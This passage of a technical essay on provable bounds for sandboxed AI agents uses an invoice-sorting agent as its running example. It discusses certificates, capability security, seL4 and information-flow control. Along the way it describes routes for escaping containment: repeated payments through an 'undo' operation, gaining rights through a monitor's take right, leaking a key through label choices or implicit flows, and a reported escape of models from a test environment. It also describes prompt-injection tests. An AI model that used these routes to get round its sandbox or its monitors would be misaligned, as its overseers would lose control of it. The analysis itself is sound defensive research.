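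If we can find a set of states that contains the start, contains no state in C and has no way out, we can set g to 0 inside it and 1 outside, which makes the bound zero. Computer scientists call such sets invariants and have long used them to prove programs safe.

Finding a good certificate can be hard even though one always exists. Takisaka and colleagues wrote software that searches for certificates of a simple form. For one random process, where the true probability was about 0.116, it returned an upper bound of 0.505. For a model of a queue with an adversary, it found an upper bound of about 0.66 after nine minutes with one choice of settings, but no bound below 1 with another.

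Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) check certificates for models with finitely many states and actions. Verification software can have bugs and rounding errors, so they have it output a certificate along with its answer. A small separate program, which has been verified with a proof assistant, then checks the certificate's conditions state by state. The check doesn't depend on who found the certificate, so an untrusted AI could propose one, even the agent in the sandbox.

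In these finite models, the best policy for bringing about the outcome is a table with one action for each state. No agent can do better, even by using memory or randomness.

### Two certificates for the invoice agent

For the money, let

M = money paid today + €1,000 × approvals left,

where the approvals left are the invoices that still have no label.

| Operation | Money paid | Approvals left | Change in M |
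|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | No change | No change | 0 |
| Approve | Up by at most €1,000 | Down by 1 | 0 or a fall |
| Hold, reject or query | No change | Down by 1 | A fall of €1,000 |

No operation raises M. It starts at €20,000, and the money paid is never more than M, so the agent can cause at most €20,000 of payments, the same limit that counting gave. Unlike the count, this bound tightens during the day. If the agent has labelled 12 invoices and the clerk has paid €4,200, M is €12,200, and the clerk can pay at most €8,000 more. If the clerk pays with a delay, M also has to include approved invoices waiting for payment. Otherwise M would fall at each approval and rise again at each payment.

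The choice of certificate affects how much we can prove. If the protected outcome is that more than €25,000 goes out in a day, the function M/25,000 is a valid certificate, but it proves only that the outcome's probability is at most 0.8. A function that equals 1 when M is above €25,000 and 0 otherwise is also valid, and it proves that the outcome cannot happen.

The second case involves chance. Suppose that whenever the agent labels an invoice "query", the clerk opens the attachment, and that this has at most a 0.001 chance of letting malicious code into the company's network. Let k be the number of invoices without a label. Set g = 1 if a breach has occurred and g = 0.001 × k if not. A query causes a breach with some probability q ≤ 0.001, and otherwise leaves k − 1 invoices. The expected value of g afterwards is

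q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.001 × (k − 1) ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 × (k − 1) = 0.001 × k,

so it has not risen. The other labels lower g and reading leaves it alone. At the start k = 20, so the day's risk is at most 0.02 for every policy. If every query carries a risk of exactly 0.001 whatever has happened before, the smallest certificate gives 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 0.0198, so the simple bound loses almost nothing.

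The figure of 0.001 must hold for the worst attachment the agent could pick. If one attachment in a thousand is infected and the agent can tell which, it will query that one, so the average risk over ordinary invoices, which a test would measure, is the wrong number to use. The agent's tokens also renew every morning. Over 250 working days, the same calculation gives a bound of 5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With 5,000 queries at a risk of exactly 0.001 each, a breach is about 99.3% likely.

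What the agent learns along the way can matter as well. Suppose instead that each query lets the agent try one of 1,000 equally likely access codes. The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/1,000. After a failure only 999 codes remain, so the second succeeds with probability 1/999, which is already more than 0.001. The earlier certificate no longer applies. A better one is g = k/N before a breach, where k is the number of attempts left and N is the number of codes still possible. The expected value after an attempt at a new code is

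1/N + (N − 1)/N × (k − 1)/(N − 1) = k/N,

exactly what it was before. Repeating a code that has already failed only lowers g. The bound is 20/1,000 = 0.02, and an agent that never repeats a code attains it.

This works only because the state records which codes the agent still considers possible. If the state contained the true code, some attempt would be certain to succeed in each state, and no certificate could prove a bound below 1. The calculation also assumes that the company chose the code at random. Del Rio and colleagues avoid assigning probabilities to the situations in a set, because the conclusions would then depend on the probabilities chosen. If nobody can justify the probabilities, the cautious assumption is that the agent guesses right.

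### What the proof assumes

The theorem covers only the listed operations, so it assumes complete mediation, which means that every relevant action passes through the mechanism that enforces the permissions.

Small random faults do limited damage. If each step can raise the expected value of g by up to δ, the same proof gives a bound of g(s₀) + nδ after n steps. A fault that randomly lets in malicious code once per 10,000 labels would raise the day's bound from 0.02 to 0.022. A bug that the agent can find and exploit is different, because the agent will trigger it on purpose. We can then bound the risk only by g(s₀) plus the probability that such a bug exists, and the theorem doesn't help us estimate that probability.

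The list of operations also has to be correct. Suppose the company adds an "undo" button, which withdraws a label and returns the token. If the agent approves a €1,000 invoice, waits for the payment and presses "undo", the money paid stays the same but the number of approvals left goes up by one, so M rises by €1,000. The agent can then have the same invoice paid again, any number of times, unless the clerk notices. The button looks harmless, and the designer would discover the problem only by checking it against M.

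Finally, the proof assumes the permissions stay fixed. In practice, administrators grant new ones, sometimes because the agent asks. We can cover this by making the set of permissions part of the state and treating each possible grant as an operation. The certificate must then allow for everything anyone might grant. If the rules for passing on rights are general enough, no algorithm can decide whether a particular right will ever reach a particular program.

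### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no sandbox can work even in principle. Suppose a procedure could decide whether running any given program on any given input would harm people. Take an arbitrary program T and write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the procedure could be used to decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

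The proof is correct, but it concerns a demanding kind of containment. The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise allows it to act. A sandbox is not designed to allow every harmless action. The supplier register blocks both harmless and fraudulent payments to new suppliers, so nobody has to predict which are which.

Two assumptions in the argument show where it does not apply to a sandbox. First, it assumes that the machine's language contains an explicit operation that harms people, which a designer can remove from the list of permissions or ration. Second, it assumes that running T is harmless in itself, whatever T computes, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore rely on a limit that covers every program and follows from a restriction, which is the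 kind of limit a sandbox is meant to provide.

They consider restrictions, but reply that verification works only for narrow classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would use an unrestricted programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. A certificate limits none of these. Even if the invoice agent could watch every warehouse through a camera, it would still have only four labels per invoice. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. It still predicts that confinement will fail, and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless".

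The charge of pointlessness is more serious, because Alfonseca and colleagues expect people to want machines that help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, which would take much wider permissions than sorting invoices. Widening permissions can raise v but never lower it. If v reaches 1, no certificate can prove anything useful, because some policy can bring about the outcome.

The description of the world can also reintroduce undecidability. Takisaka and colleagues note that nobody can compute these probabilities for all programs with loops, so no method will find the best certificate for every sandbox. But a designer needs only one sandbox for which someone can find a certificate, and can keep that sandbox simple.

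### Harm per unit of resource

The forum post that applies linear logic to AI safety tries a shorter route to a bound. Its theorem states that an agent with finite resources R can do at most R of harm. The proof assumes that each harmful action i uses up an amount rᵢ and does at most f(rᵢ) of harm, where f is an increasing function. It then argues that

f(r₁) + f(r₂) + … ≤ f(r₁ + r₂ + …) ≤ f(R).

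The first inequality does not follow. Let f(r) = √r, which is increasing, and take two actions that use 1 unit each. Their total harm can reach √1 + √1 = 2, but f(1 + 1) = √2 ≈ 1.41. An agent that splits 1 unit equally among n actions can do a total harm of n × √(1/n) = √n, which exceeds any limit if n is large enough. Even if the inequality held, it would only bound the harm by f(R). Bounding it by R also requires assuming that f(R) ≤ R.

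The argument works if each unit of resource allows at most a fixed amount of harm, κ. Then f(r) ≤ κr, and the total is at most κR. The certificate for the invoice agent's money has this form, with one approval as the unit and κ = €1,000. The €1,000 limit comes from the clerk's rules, not from the scarcity of approvals. Many computing resources have no such limit on harm per unit. A command that deletes a database may use no more processor time than one that lists its contents, so capping processor time does little to limit the damage.

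### Cryptography as a worked precedent

Cryptographers already use resource theories to prove security against an intelligent adversary. *Categorical composable cryptography* (Broadbent and Karvonen, 2021) treats things such as secret keys and communication channels as resources, and protocols as ways to convert some resources into others. It takes this idea from an earlier approach called constructive cryptography and connects it with the general definition of a resource theory by Coecke and colleagues.

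Their main example is the one-time pad. Alice wants to send Bob a message that Eve cannot read. They have a channel that Eve can listen to but not alter, and a random key as long as the message. If the message is 0110 and the key is 1011, Alice flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1 and sends 1101. Bob flips the same bits back and recovers 0110. Eve sees 1101, but every four-bit message is still equally compatible with it. The protocol has made the conversion

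shared key + channel that Eve can hear → channel that Eve cannot hear.

An ordinary conversion only has to work if everyone follows instructions. To define security, Broadbent and Karvonen introduce an attack model, which lists everything attackers could make happen in place of each step of a protocol. A protocol that builds an ideal resource from real ones is secure if every attack on the protocol has the same result as some attack on the ideal resource. For the one-time pad, Eve can attack by reading what Alice sends. With the ideal channel, she could get the same result by making up four random bits, so listening gives her no advantage.

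Their central theorem is that secure protocols remain secure when run one after another or side by side. Earlier definitions of security did not always guarantee this. For example, researchers proved quantum key distribution secure in the 1990s, but later realised that their definition did not guarantee security once the key was used, because a leak of part of the key could expose the rest. In the extended *Categorical Composable Cryptography* (2022), Broadbent and Karvonen also allow protocols that only approximate the ideal resource, and show that the error of a combined protocol is at most the sum of the errors of its parts.

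The framework also yields impossibility results. One concerns bit commitment, in which Alice fixes a bit that Bob cannot read until she reveals it and that she cannot change in the meantime. Broadbent and Karvonen use diagrams to reprove that no protocol can give two parties a bit commitment that is secure in this sense if they have only a communication channel.

We can describe a sandbox in the same way, although for AI agents this is only a suggestion. The ideal resource is an interface that passes on one of four labels per invoice and nothing else. The real resources are an operating system, a network and a clerk, and the agent is the adversary. Suppose someone proved that whatever the agent can achieve through the real system, it could also achieve through the ideal interface, with the probability of any event differing by at most ε. A certified bound of b for the ideal interface would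 then imply a bound of b + ε for the real system.

Engineers would prove complete mediation from assumptions about the sandbox's parts instead of assuming it for the whole sandbox, and they could replace one part without redoing the rest of the proof. But the proof would still depend on the attack model. For example, a one-time pad is perfectly secure against an eavesdropper who can only listen to the channel, but gives no protection if she also has a copy of the key.

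## Capability-based security: how authority spreads

The certificates for the invoice agent treat its permissions as fixed, but in most computer systems permissions change while programs run, because programs pass rights to one another. In capability-based systems, rights can spread only along known paths. Several theorems about these systems have the form we want, because they hold for every program.

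### References that carry rights

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capabilities in 1966, for computers that ran many people's programs at once. In their design, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each capability points to one object, such as a block of memory or a printer, and records what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not change it. A program uses an object by giving the position of the object's capability in the list. It cannot use anything that is not on its list, and only the operating system can edit the list.

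On most desktop computers, a program instead requests a file by name, and the operating system checks whether the person who started the program may open it. A game can therefore usually read any file that its player can read.

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, describes the modern version of the idea, the object-capability model. An object here is anything that can hold references and respond to messages, from a whole program to a small part of one. A reference identifies an object and also gives its holder the right to use it. Program B can obtain a reference to object C in only four ways:

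- B already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
- B creates C.
- Another program, A, holds a reference to C and includes it when creating B.
- A holds references to both B and C, and sends B a message that contains the reference to C.

In Miller's phrase, "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of objects with no references between them can never become connected, whatever programs they run, because no object can give either group a reference to the other.

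A program can also pass on less authority than it holds, which security engineers call attenuation. For example, A can give B a reference to an intermediary that only answers requests to read a file, instead of a reference to the file itself. Dennis and Van Horn's design already included a form of attenuation. A computation could start a subordinate computation and grant it entries from its own list, optionally with fewer rights, but it could not grant a right it did not have.

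An access graph shows who holds references to what. For the invoice agent it has these arrows:

| Holder | Object | What the reference allows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The day's invoices | Read |
| Agent | Key folder | Read |
| Agent | Label box | Send one of four labels per invoice |
| Clerk | Label box | Read |
| Clerk | Supplier register | Read |
| Clerk | Bank account | Pay approved invoices, up to €1,000 each, to listed suppliers |
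| Accountant | Supplier register | Read and edit |

The agent has no arrow to the register or the bank account, and it cannot receive one because the label box carries labels in one direction and no references. So the agent will never hold the right to edit the register, whatever policy it follows.

Miller points out that access to data depends on knowledge, not permission, so capabilities do not control data in this way. A program that can work out a number can have it, even if the number is someone's private key. Removing the key folder from the agent's list would stop the agent from reading the key there. But once the agent has read the key, no rule about references prevents it from spelling the key out in labels. Passwords are also a problem because they are data that work as rights. If a system accepts a password from anyone who types it, rights can spread without following any arrow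 in the graph.

### Permission and authority

Miller illustrates the difference between permission and authority with a password file. Program B does not have permission to write to the file. Program A does, and it writes whatever text B sends it. B therefore has the authority to write to the file but not the permission. The clerk in the invoice example corresponds to A.

We can read permissions off the access graph. Authority also depends on how the programs and people along each path behave, which is usually impossible to predict in full. Miller therefore calculates a set that contains every effect the agent can cause and possibly others, so the agent can't cause any effect outside it.

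| Set | What it contains | How hard it is to calculate | Does it include indirect effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | Rights the program holds now | Trivial | No |
| Topology-based bound on permissions | Rights that could ever reach it, given only the graph and the rules for passing rights on | Easy | No |
| Eventual authority | Effects it will actually be able to cause | Intractable | Yes |
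| Behaviour-based bound on authority | Effects that remain possible once we take into account how some of the intermediaries behave | Feasible with some work | Yes |
| Topology-based bound on authority | Effects that are possible if every intermediary cooperates | Easy | Yes |

Miller calls analyses based only on permissions unsafe because they leave out everything a program can do through other programs. For the invoice agent, both sets of permissions contain the same three rights, none of which concerns money.

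The topology-based bound, by contrast, overestimates the agent's authority. A path runs from the agent through the label box and the clerk to the bank account, so the bound does not rule out the agent emptying the account. It does prove that the agent cannot change the register, even with the clerk's full cooperation, because the clerk can only read it. If the clerk could email the accountant, there would be a path to the register and the proof would fail.

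The limit of €20,000 a day depends on the clerk following the payment rules, so the certificate M is a behaviour-based bound on authority that includes an amount. Miller's definitions are informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions for a small programming language and describes how the different bounds are related.

### The confused deputy

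Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about how a program can accidentally let someone use its authority. The time-sharing company Tymshare had a compiler that could write debugging information to any file the user named. Hardy's colleagues also wanted it to collect statistics, so they gave it the right to write in its own directory, which held the statistics file and also the company's billing records. A user gave the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging information, and the compiler passed the name on. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to make it, and the billing records were lost.

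The code for writing debugging information was correct until someone gave the compiler an extra right for an unrelated purpose. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources.

With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a reference to the output file instead of a name. A user who has no reference to the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler. The compiler uses its own separate reference for the statistics, so it cannot confuse the two references.

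A safety bound has to account for deputies, because a deputy adds an operation to the agent's list. Anyone who could type the billing file's name could destroy the file, although no user had permission to write to it. The clerk would be this kind of deputy if the agent could send an account number with each approval. But the agent can only choose a label, and the clerk looks up the account in the register, so the agent cannot name an account.

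An AI agent can also be a confused deputy. It works with its owner's rights while reading text from strangers, and hidden instructions in that text can change what it does with those rights. Capabilities help less here than they did with the compiler, because a language model that holds one reference for paying suppliers and another for reading email still has to choose when to use each, and the hidden instructions can influence that choice.

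### When we can decide where rights will spread

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied the general question of whether a particular program can ever acquire a particular right to a particular object, given who holds which rights now and the rules for changing them. Their model is a table with a row for each program, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. The rules are commands of the form "if these rights are in these cells, make these changes", where a change can add or remove a right, a row or a column.

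They proved that an algorithm can answer the question in some restricted cases, but no algorithm can answer it in general, because the table can imitate a computer. The rights in a sequence of cells stand for the symbols in the computer's memory, and each command carries out one step of its program. We can write the commands so that the right leaks if and only if the program stops, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program stops.

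Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and repaired two errors in the 1976 paper. One is in a proof about systems whose commands each make a single change; the proof wrongly assumed that deletions could be ignored. The other concerns the step from one version of the question to another. The general question is still undecidable after the repairs.

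This result shows that the question is undecidable under some sets of rules, which Miller calls "depressingly easy" to design. Miller complains that people often misread the result as proof that the question is never decidable. A sandbox designer can choose rules under which it is decidable.

The take-grant model is the best-known example. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, analysed it as a graph in which an arrow from x to y shows the rights that x has over y. Two of the rights, take and grant, control how other rights move. There are four rules:

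- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, and y has a right to z, then x can acquire that right to z.
- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, and x has a right to z, then x can give that right to y.
- **Create:** x can create a new object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights that it has.

The consequences are not always obvious. Suppose the company adds a monitor, a program with the take right over the agent so that it can confiscate the agent's rights. The monitor also has the right to pay from the bank account. It looks as though rights can move only from the agent to the monitor, but if both programs cooperate the agent can acquire the right to pay:

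| Step | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent creates an object v | The agent has take and grant over v |
| 2 | The monitor takes the agent's grant right over v | The monitor has grant over v |
| 3 | The monitor grants v the right to pay | v has the right to pay |
| 4 | The agent takes the right to pay from v | The agent has the right to pay |

Similar derivations work for the other arrangements of take and grant, so the direction of the arrow makes no difference when both sides cooperate. If everything in the graph can act, a program can acquire a right exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in any direction, connects it to something that has the right. A computer can check this in one pass through the graph, in time proportional to the graph's size. Passive objects such as files complicate the condition, but the check still takes linear time and accounts for programs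 that create any number of new objects.

A topology-based bound on permissions assumes that the monitor might cooperate, which is the right assumption if an attacker could take control of it.

### The set of reachable rights as a monotone

A short derivation connects these results to resource theories. The things being transformed are access graphs, and the free operations are all those the object-capability rules allow: passing on references, attenuating them, creating objects and giving up references.

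Some references are channels through which further references can travel. Let K be the agent together with everything connected to it by a chain of such channels, in either direction. To be cautious, we treat all of K as working for the agent. Now define

D(s) is the set of all pairs (x, r) where x existed at the start and some member of K has the right r to x, or a wider right that includes r.

If s → t, then D(t) ⊆ D(s). To prove this we check each operation:

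- Passing on a reference moves a right from one member of K to another, either unchanged or narrower. The pair was already in D.
- Creating an object adds rights to the new object, but not to anything that existed at the start. The creator can equip the new object only with rights it already has.
- Giving up a reference can only remove pairs from D.

No operation brings an outsider into K, because an introduction requires a program that is already connected to both sides. D is therefore a set-valued monotone, where "no larger" means "contained in". We can turn it into ordinary monotones by giving each pair the value 1 if it is in D and 0 otherwise. If the protected outcome requires a right outside D, that pair's monotone starts at 0 and stays there. This certifies that the outcome has probability zero under every policy.

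The proof depends on attenuation working in one direction only. If a bug lets a program exchange a read-only reference for one that also allows writing, D can grow.

For the invoice agent, D contains the right to read the invoices, the right to read the key folder and the right to send labels. D is the same on a day when the clerk pays nothing and a day when the clerk pays €20,000, so it lacks several things that a safety bound may need:

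- **Quantity.** D contains the right to send labels whether the agent has one token left or a million. A program can use an ordinary reference any number of times.
- **Probability.** A right to try access codes counts the same whether the agent is certain to succeed or has one chance in a thousand.
- **Value.** A right to pay €1 and a right to pay €1 million are each a single element. Counting the elements would produce a number, but it would rank the right to read ten lunch menus above the right to empty a bank account.

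A designer can still use D to find out which effects need a numerical bound. The agent has no path to editing the register, so nobody needs to estimate how much damage it could do there. It does have a path to making payments, so payments need a certificate such as M.

### Proofs about the software that enforces capabilities

All of this assumes that no program can forge a reference or get round the rules. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a failure of that assumption in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the program that was supposed to be their only way out. In most sandboxes, similar flaws could be anywhere in an operating system too large to verify.

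seL4 is a much smaller operating system kernel, of about 10,000 lines, that controls every access through capabilities. Its developers have proofs, checked by a computer, of three properties. The program code does what the kernel's specification says. A component can change only what its capabilities give it authority over, which the developers call integrity. And a component can learn only what its capabilities let it read, which they call confidentiality. Integrity does not depend on what program runs inside a component, so it holds for an AI agent however capable the model becomes.

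The proofs cover particular configurations of the seL4 kernel on particular hardware. They assume that the hardware works and the system starts up correctly, and they do not cover timing channels, in which one component learns something from how long another takes. Alhindi ran AI agents on a debug build of seL4 on an emulated processor, which the proofs do not cover. The tool that sets up the components is not yet verified either. The prototype shows that such a system is practical, but the full guarantee would need a verified configuration.

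Alhindi's main example is an accounts department of five agents. The agent that approves payments and the agent that makes them have separate channels to the bank software, so neither can pay anyone alone. With each call, the kernel sends the bank software a number that identifies the caller and that the caller cannot change. seL4 also treats processor time as a capability. Each agent has a budget of 20 milliseconds per period, so an agent that floods the bank software with requests uses up only its own time. Capability systems can therefore handle quantities, but someone has to build in support for each one.

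Alhindi also ran part of AgentDojo, a set of tests that hide an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. With access to every function, the agent carried out the attack in 48% of 747 runs. When the kernel allowed only the functions the user's task needed, the rate fell to 7%, and the kernel refused 2,095 calls. The agent completed 58% of the ordinary tasks under these restrictions and 68% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The allowed functions came from AgentDojo's own solutions, so these results are close to a best case. Someone who grants permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more.

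In a further test, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. This test is closer to the theorem we want because the result does not depend on whether the attacker can trick the model. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when all functions were available. With the restrictions in place, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks (73%), and the other 67 succeeded using only functions that the task needed.

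Every successful attack under the restrictions therefore stayed within the agent's permissions, as the theory predicts. In the runs with a real model, about half of the successful attacks used a function for sending money. The agent needed this function to pay a bill but used it to pay the attacker, which was possible because the capability did not restrict the recipient. The supplier register provides this restriction for the invoice agent. Attenuation could provide it here by giving the agent a go-between that pays only listed accounts.

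A programming language can also enforce capabilities before any code runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its actions as short Scala programs. The compiler works out which capabilities each piece of code could use and rejects code that could use more than it declares. Secret data arrive in a wrapper. The agent's code can apply a function to the contents only if the function uses no capabilities, and the result stays wrapped. The code can therefore have a separate, trusted model summarise a secret report, but it cannot print the summary where the agent would see it or send it over the network.

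Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a project containing secrets, making 131 attempts to extract the secrets from each model. None succeeded when the secrets were wrapped. Without the wrapper, the secrets leaked in 2 attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 with MiniMax M2.5. Writing programs in Scala did not make the agents much worse at other work. Three models did slightly better than usual on simulated customer service. The one they also tested on software repairs solved 41.7% of them instead of 43.3%.

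If the invoice agent's key were in such a wrapper, any label calculated from it would be wrapped too, and the agent could not send it. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing, so code could still leak one bit by running longer when the secret has a certain value. They also exclude outside commands that the agent's program starts, which could leak the secret too, because the compiler cannot check them. An agent can give a helper a subset of its own capabilities, and the compiler will reject code from the helper that needs more. Odersky and colleagues have not yet evaluated this with teams of agents.

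Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, applies the same principle to skills, which are downloadable add-ons for agents. Bhardwaj proves that, in an environment that enforces capabilities, the authority a skill can gain is again a subset of the authority that follows from the capabilities it declares.

The accompanying scanner raised no false alarms in a test on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, but its overall score implies that it missed 20 malicious skills. A malicious skill can still satisfy the theorem, for instance if it declares access to the network and the user's files and then uses both to steal data.

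### Resources that an agent acquires

The definition of D covers only objects that exist at the start. This is a serious gap for agents that can open accounts, rent computers or start other agents. A new object inside a capability system can do no more than its creator allows, but an outside company can sell an agent something with powers that nothing in the system had before.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* gives three examples in which a limit on spending does not help:

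- **An over-powerful credential.** A task may spend $20 on one isolated computer with read-only access. The payment, the order and the delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks.
- **Free workers.** The rules allow one active helper. The agent uses four aliases to sign up for four free ones, at a cost of zero.
- **A refund.** The agent buys access to a service and gets its money back, but the credential still works. The budget is full again and the agent has kept the access.

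The paper proves that for any positive spending limit, some sequence of free acquisitions stays within the limit but breaks a rule about what the agent may hold. It also proves that if two purchases can produce identical records but deliver resources with different powers, and only one is acceptable, no rule based only on the transaction records can classify both correctly.

Its solution is to quarantine each new resource. A trusted program, the broker, receives the credential and queries the provider about what the credential can do. The broker then checks whether the agent's resources, including the new one, would still satisfy all the rules. If so, it gives the agent a reference to the resource but keeps the credential. Each later use needs its own single-use permit.

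The paper proves eight properties of this design:

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Quarantine non-authority | Paying for a resource or receiving it does not make it usable |
| Backed activation | Every usable resource traces back to exactly one original grant that is still valid |
| Acquisition non-amplification | The resources together allow no effect that does not follow from the grant, and all joint limits hold |
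| Split non-evasion | Splitting an acquisition among orders, aliases or helpers does not get round a limit |
| Crash-safe at-most-once activation | A crash or a repeated request cannot turn one acquisition into two usable resources |
| Refund non-resurrection | A refund does not free up room for another resource |
| Epoch non-inheritance | Old permits stop working when the rules, identities or resources they depend on change |
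| Resource-to-effect confinement | Every effect the broker accepts follows from a valid grant and uses up a single-use permit |

Non-amplification extends the argument about D to acquired resources. It states that

effects allowed by the agent's active resources ⊆ effects that follow from the original grant.

The joint limits add conditions that a plain set of rights cannot express. For example, one limit might let an agent hold at most one worker, and another might let it read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both. Under each limit, giving up or narrowing a resource must never make an acceptable collection unacceptable. The number of single-use permits also matters, because the agent cannot use the same permit twice.

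The properties depend on up to eleven assumptions. One is complete mediation, and another is that the broker can find out everything relevant about what a resource can do, or at least put a reliable upper limit on it. A resource stays in quarantine if the broker can do neither. The paper excludes side channels, social engineering and resources that the agent uses outside the broker's view.

Small-scale tests of the software were consistent with the proofs. The software accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, which together contained 810 events. A separate checker gave the same results on these 60 sequences and on 40 others, and detected all 89 attempts to tamper with the records. In a test with Docker, a system for running programs in isolated containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorization.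 The developers wrote these cases themselves, so the tests mainly show that the software follows its design.

Using the design with real providers would take more work. The paper examined 32 units of documentation from five sources, and none of them alone supplied all the information the broker needs. The broker also handles only kinds of resource that someone has described in advance, with rules that a computer can always finish checking. The design does not cover every possible acquisition, because Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's theorem rules out a general method for doing so.

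## Information-flow control: bounding what leaks

Rules about references cannot stop the invoice agent from spelling out a key that it has already read. Information-flow control tracks the information itself.

### Tags and noninterference

In the basic method, which Dorothy Denning proposed in 1976, every piece of data carries a tag (she called it a security class), and an order on the tags determines where the data may go. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example with two marks, S for secret and U for untrusted. A tag is any set of these marks, so there are four tags: {}, {S}, {U} and {S, U}. Data may move to a place whose tag includes all of the data's marks, and a result gets every mark that any of its inputs had. Mathematicians call such an order a lattice, because any two tags have a smallest tag that covers both.

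To protect secrecy, the company marks the key S and lets the label box accept only data without that mark. If the agent works out a label from the key, the label also carries S and the box rejects it. To protect integrity, invoices carry the mark U because outsiders write them. If the bank account accepts only instructions without U, no outsider can influence a payment.

Tags are a mechanism. The property they should achieve is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. For secrecy, it means that changing the secret changes nothing that a given observer sees. If O(k, v) is what the observer sees when the key is k and all other inputs are v, then

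O(k, v) = O(k′, v) for all k, k′ and v.

If the agent makes random choices, O is the probability distribution over what the observer might see. For integrity, k is the text of the invoices and O is the list of payments.

The agent doesn't need the key to sort invoices, so the company can achieve noninterference for the key without tags by removing the key folder. The labels then don't depend on the key under any policy, provided the agent hasn't learned the key elsewhere.

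If the folder stays, a program has to track the marks through conditional branches as well as calculations. Suppose the agent writes code with two variables, a and b, which both start at 1 and carry no marks. The code sets a to 0 if the first bit of the key is 1, then sets b to 0 if a is still 1.

| First bit of the key | Final value of a | Final value of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, marked S | 1, no mark |
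| 0 | 1, no mark | 0, no mark |

The variable b always equals the secret bit, but a tracker that marks a variable only when the code changes it never marks b, so the agent can send b. J. S. Fenton described this trick in 1974, and Garby and colleagues found that it works against CaMeL, a 2025 system for protecting language-model agents.

One remedy is to stop any run that is about to change an unmarked variable because of a secret. In the example, the run then stops if the bit is 1 and finishes if it is 0, so anyone who can see whether it finished still learns the bit. Most proofs establish only termination-insensitive noninterference, which permits this leak because it ignores what an observer learns from a run that never finishes. Leaking a single bit may not matter, but Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL restarts failed runs in a loop outside its tracker. An attacker could use the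 loop to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

### Declassification and endorsement

Strict noninterference rules out most useful agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free hours. The user wants these replies, but they depend on private data, so noninterference forbids them. Applied to integrity, strict noninterference would also forbid the invoice agent's job, because every payment should depend on an invoice that an outsider wrote.

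Practical systems therefore allow exceptions. Declassification removes the mark S under a stated rule, such as "the assistant may reveal free hours but not the names of meetings". Endorsement removes the mark U. Garby and colleagues describe an agent that reads an untrusted email, assigns it one of a fixed set of categories, and endorses that category as the subject line of a reply. With n categories, the email's author can influence the subject line by at most log₂ n bits and cannot insert any text.

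The invoice agent's label box is the same kind of endorsement, because an outsider can influence only which of four labels an invoice gets.

An exception can also leak more than its author intended. If the company treats all four labels as safe to release, the agent can leak the key 2 bits at a time through its choice of label. To judge whether that is acceptable, we need to know how much the labels reveal.

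### Measuring a leak

McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering*, describe a program that handles a secret as a channel. This is a table C, in which C(x, y) is the probability of output y when the secret is x. Let π(x) be the probability that the observer gives to x beforehand. With one guess, the observer's best chance of naming the secret is

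V(π) = the largest π(x).

After seeing the output, the average best chance is

V(π, C) = Σ over y of the largest π(x) C(x, y).

Leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a correct guess with the output and the chance without it. If the output makes a correct guess eight times as likely, it leaks 3 bits.

Shannon entropy is a less reliable measure of this danger. For example, one program might always print the first 64 bits of a random 128-bit key, while another tosses a coin and prints either the whole key or nothing. Both leave the observer with 64 bits of entropy on average, but the chance of guessing the key is 2⁻⁶⁴ with the first program and just over 1/2 with the second.

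A simple bound covers every channel. No C(x, y) exceeds 1, so each term in the sum is at most V(π). A channel with n possible outputs therefore satisfies

V(π, C) ≤ n × V(π).

For the invoice agent, V(π) is 2⁻¹²⁸ and a day's labels have 2⁴⁰ possible sequences. Any policy, even a random one, gives some table C with at most 2⁴⁰ outputs.

| Days of labels | Possible sequences | Chance of guessing the key is at most |
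|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁸ |
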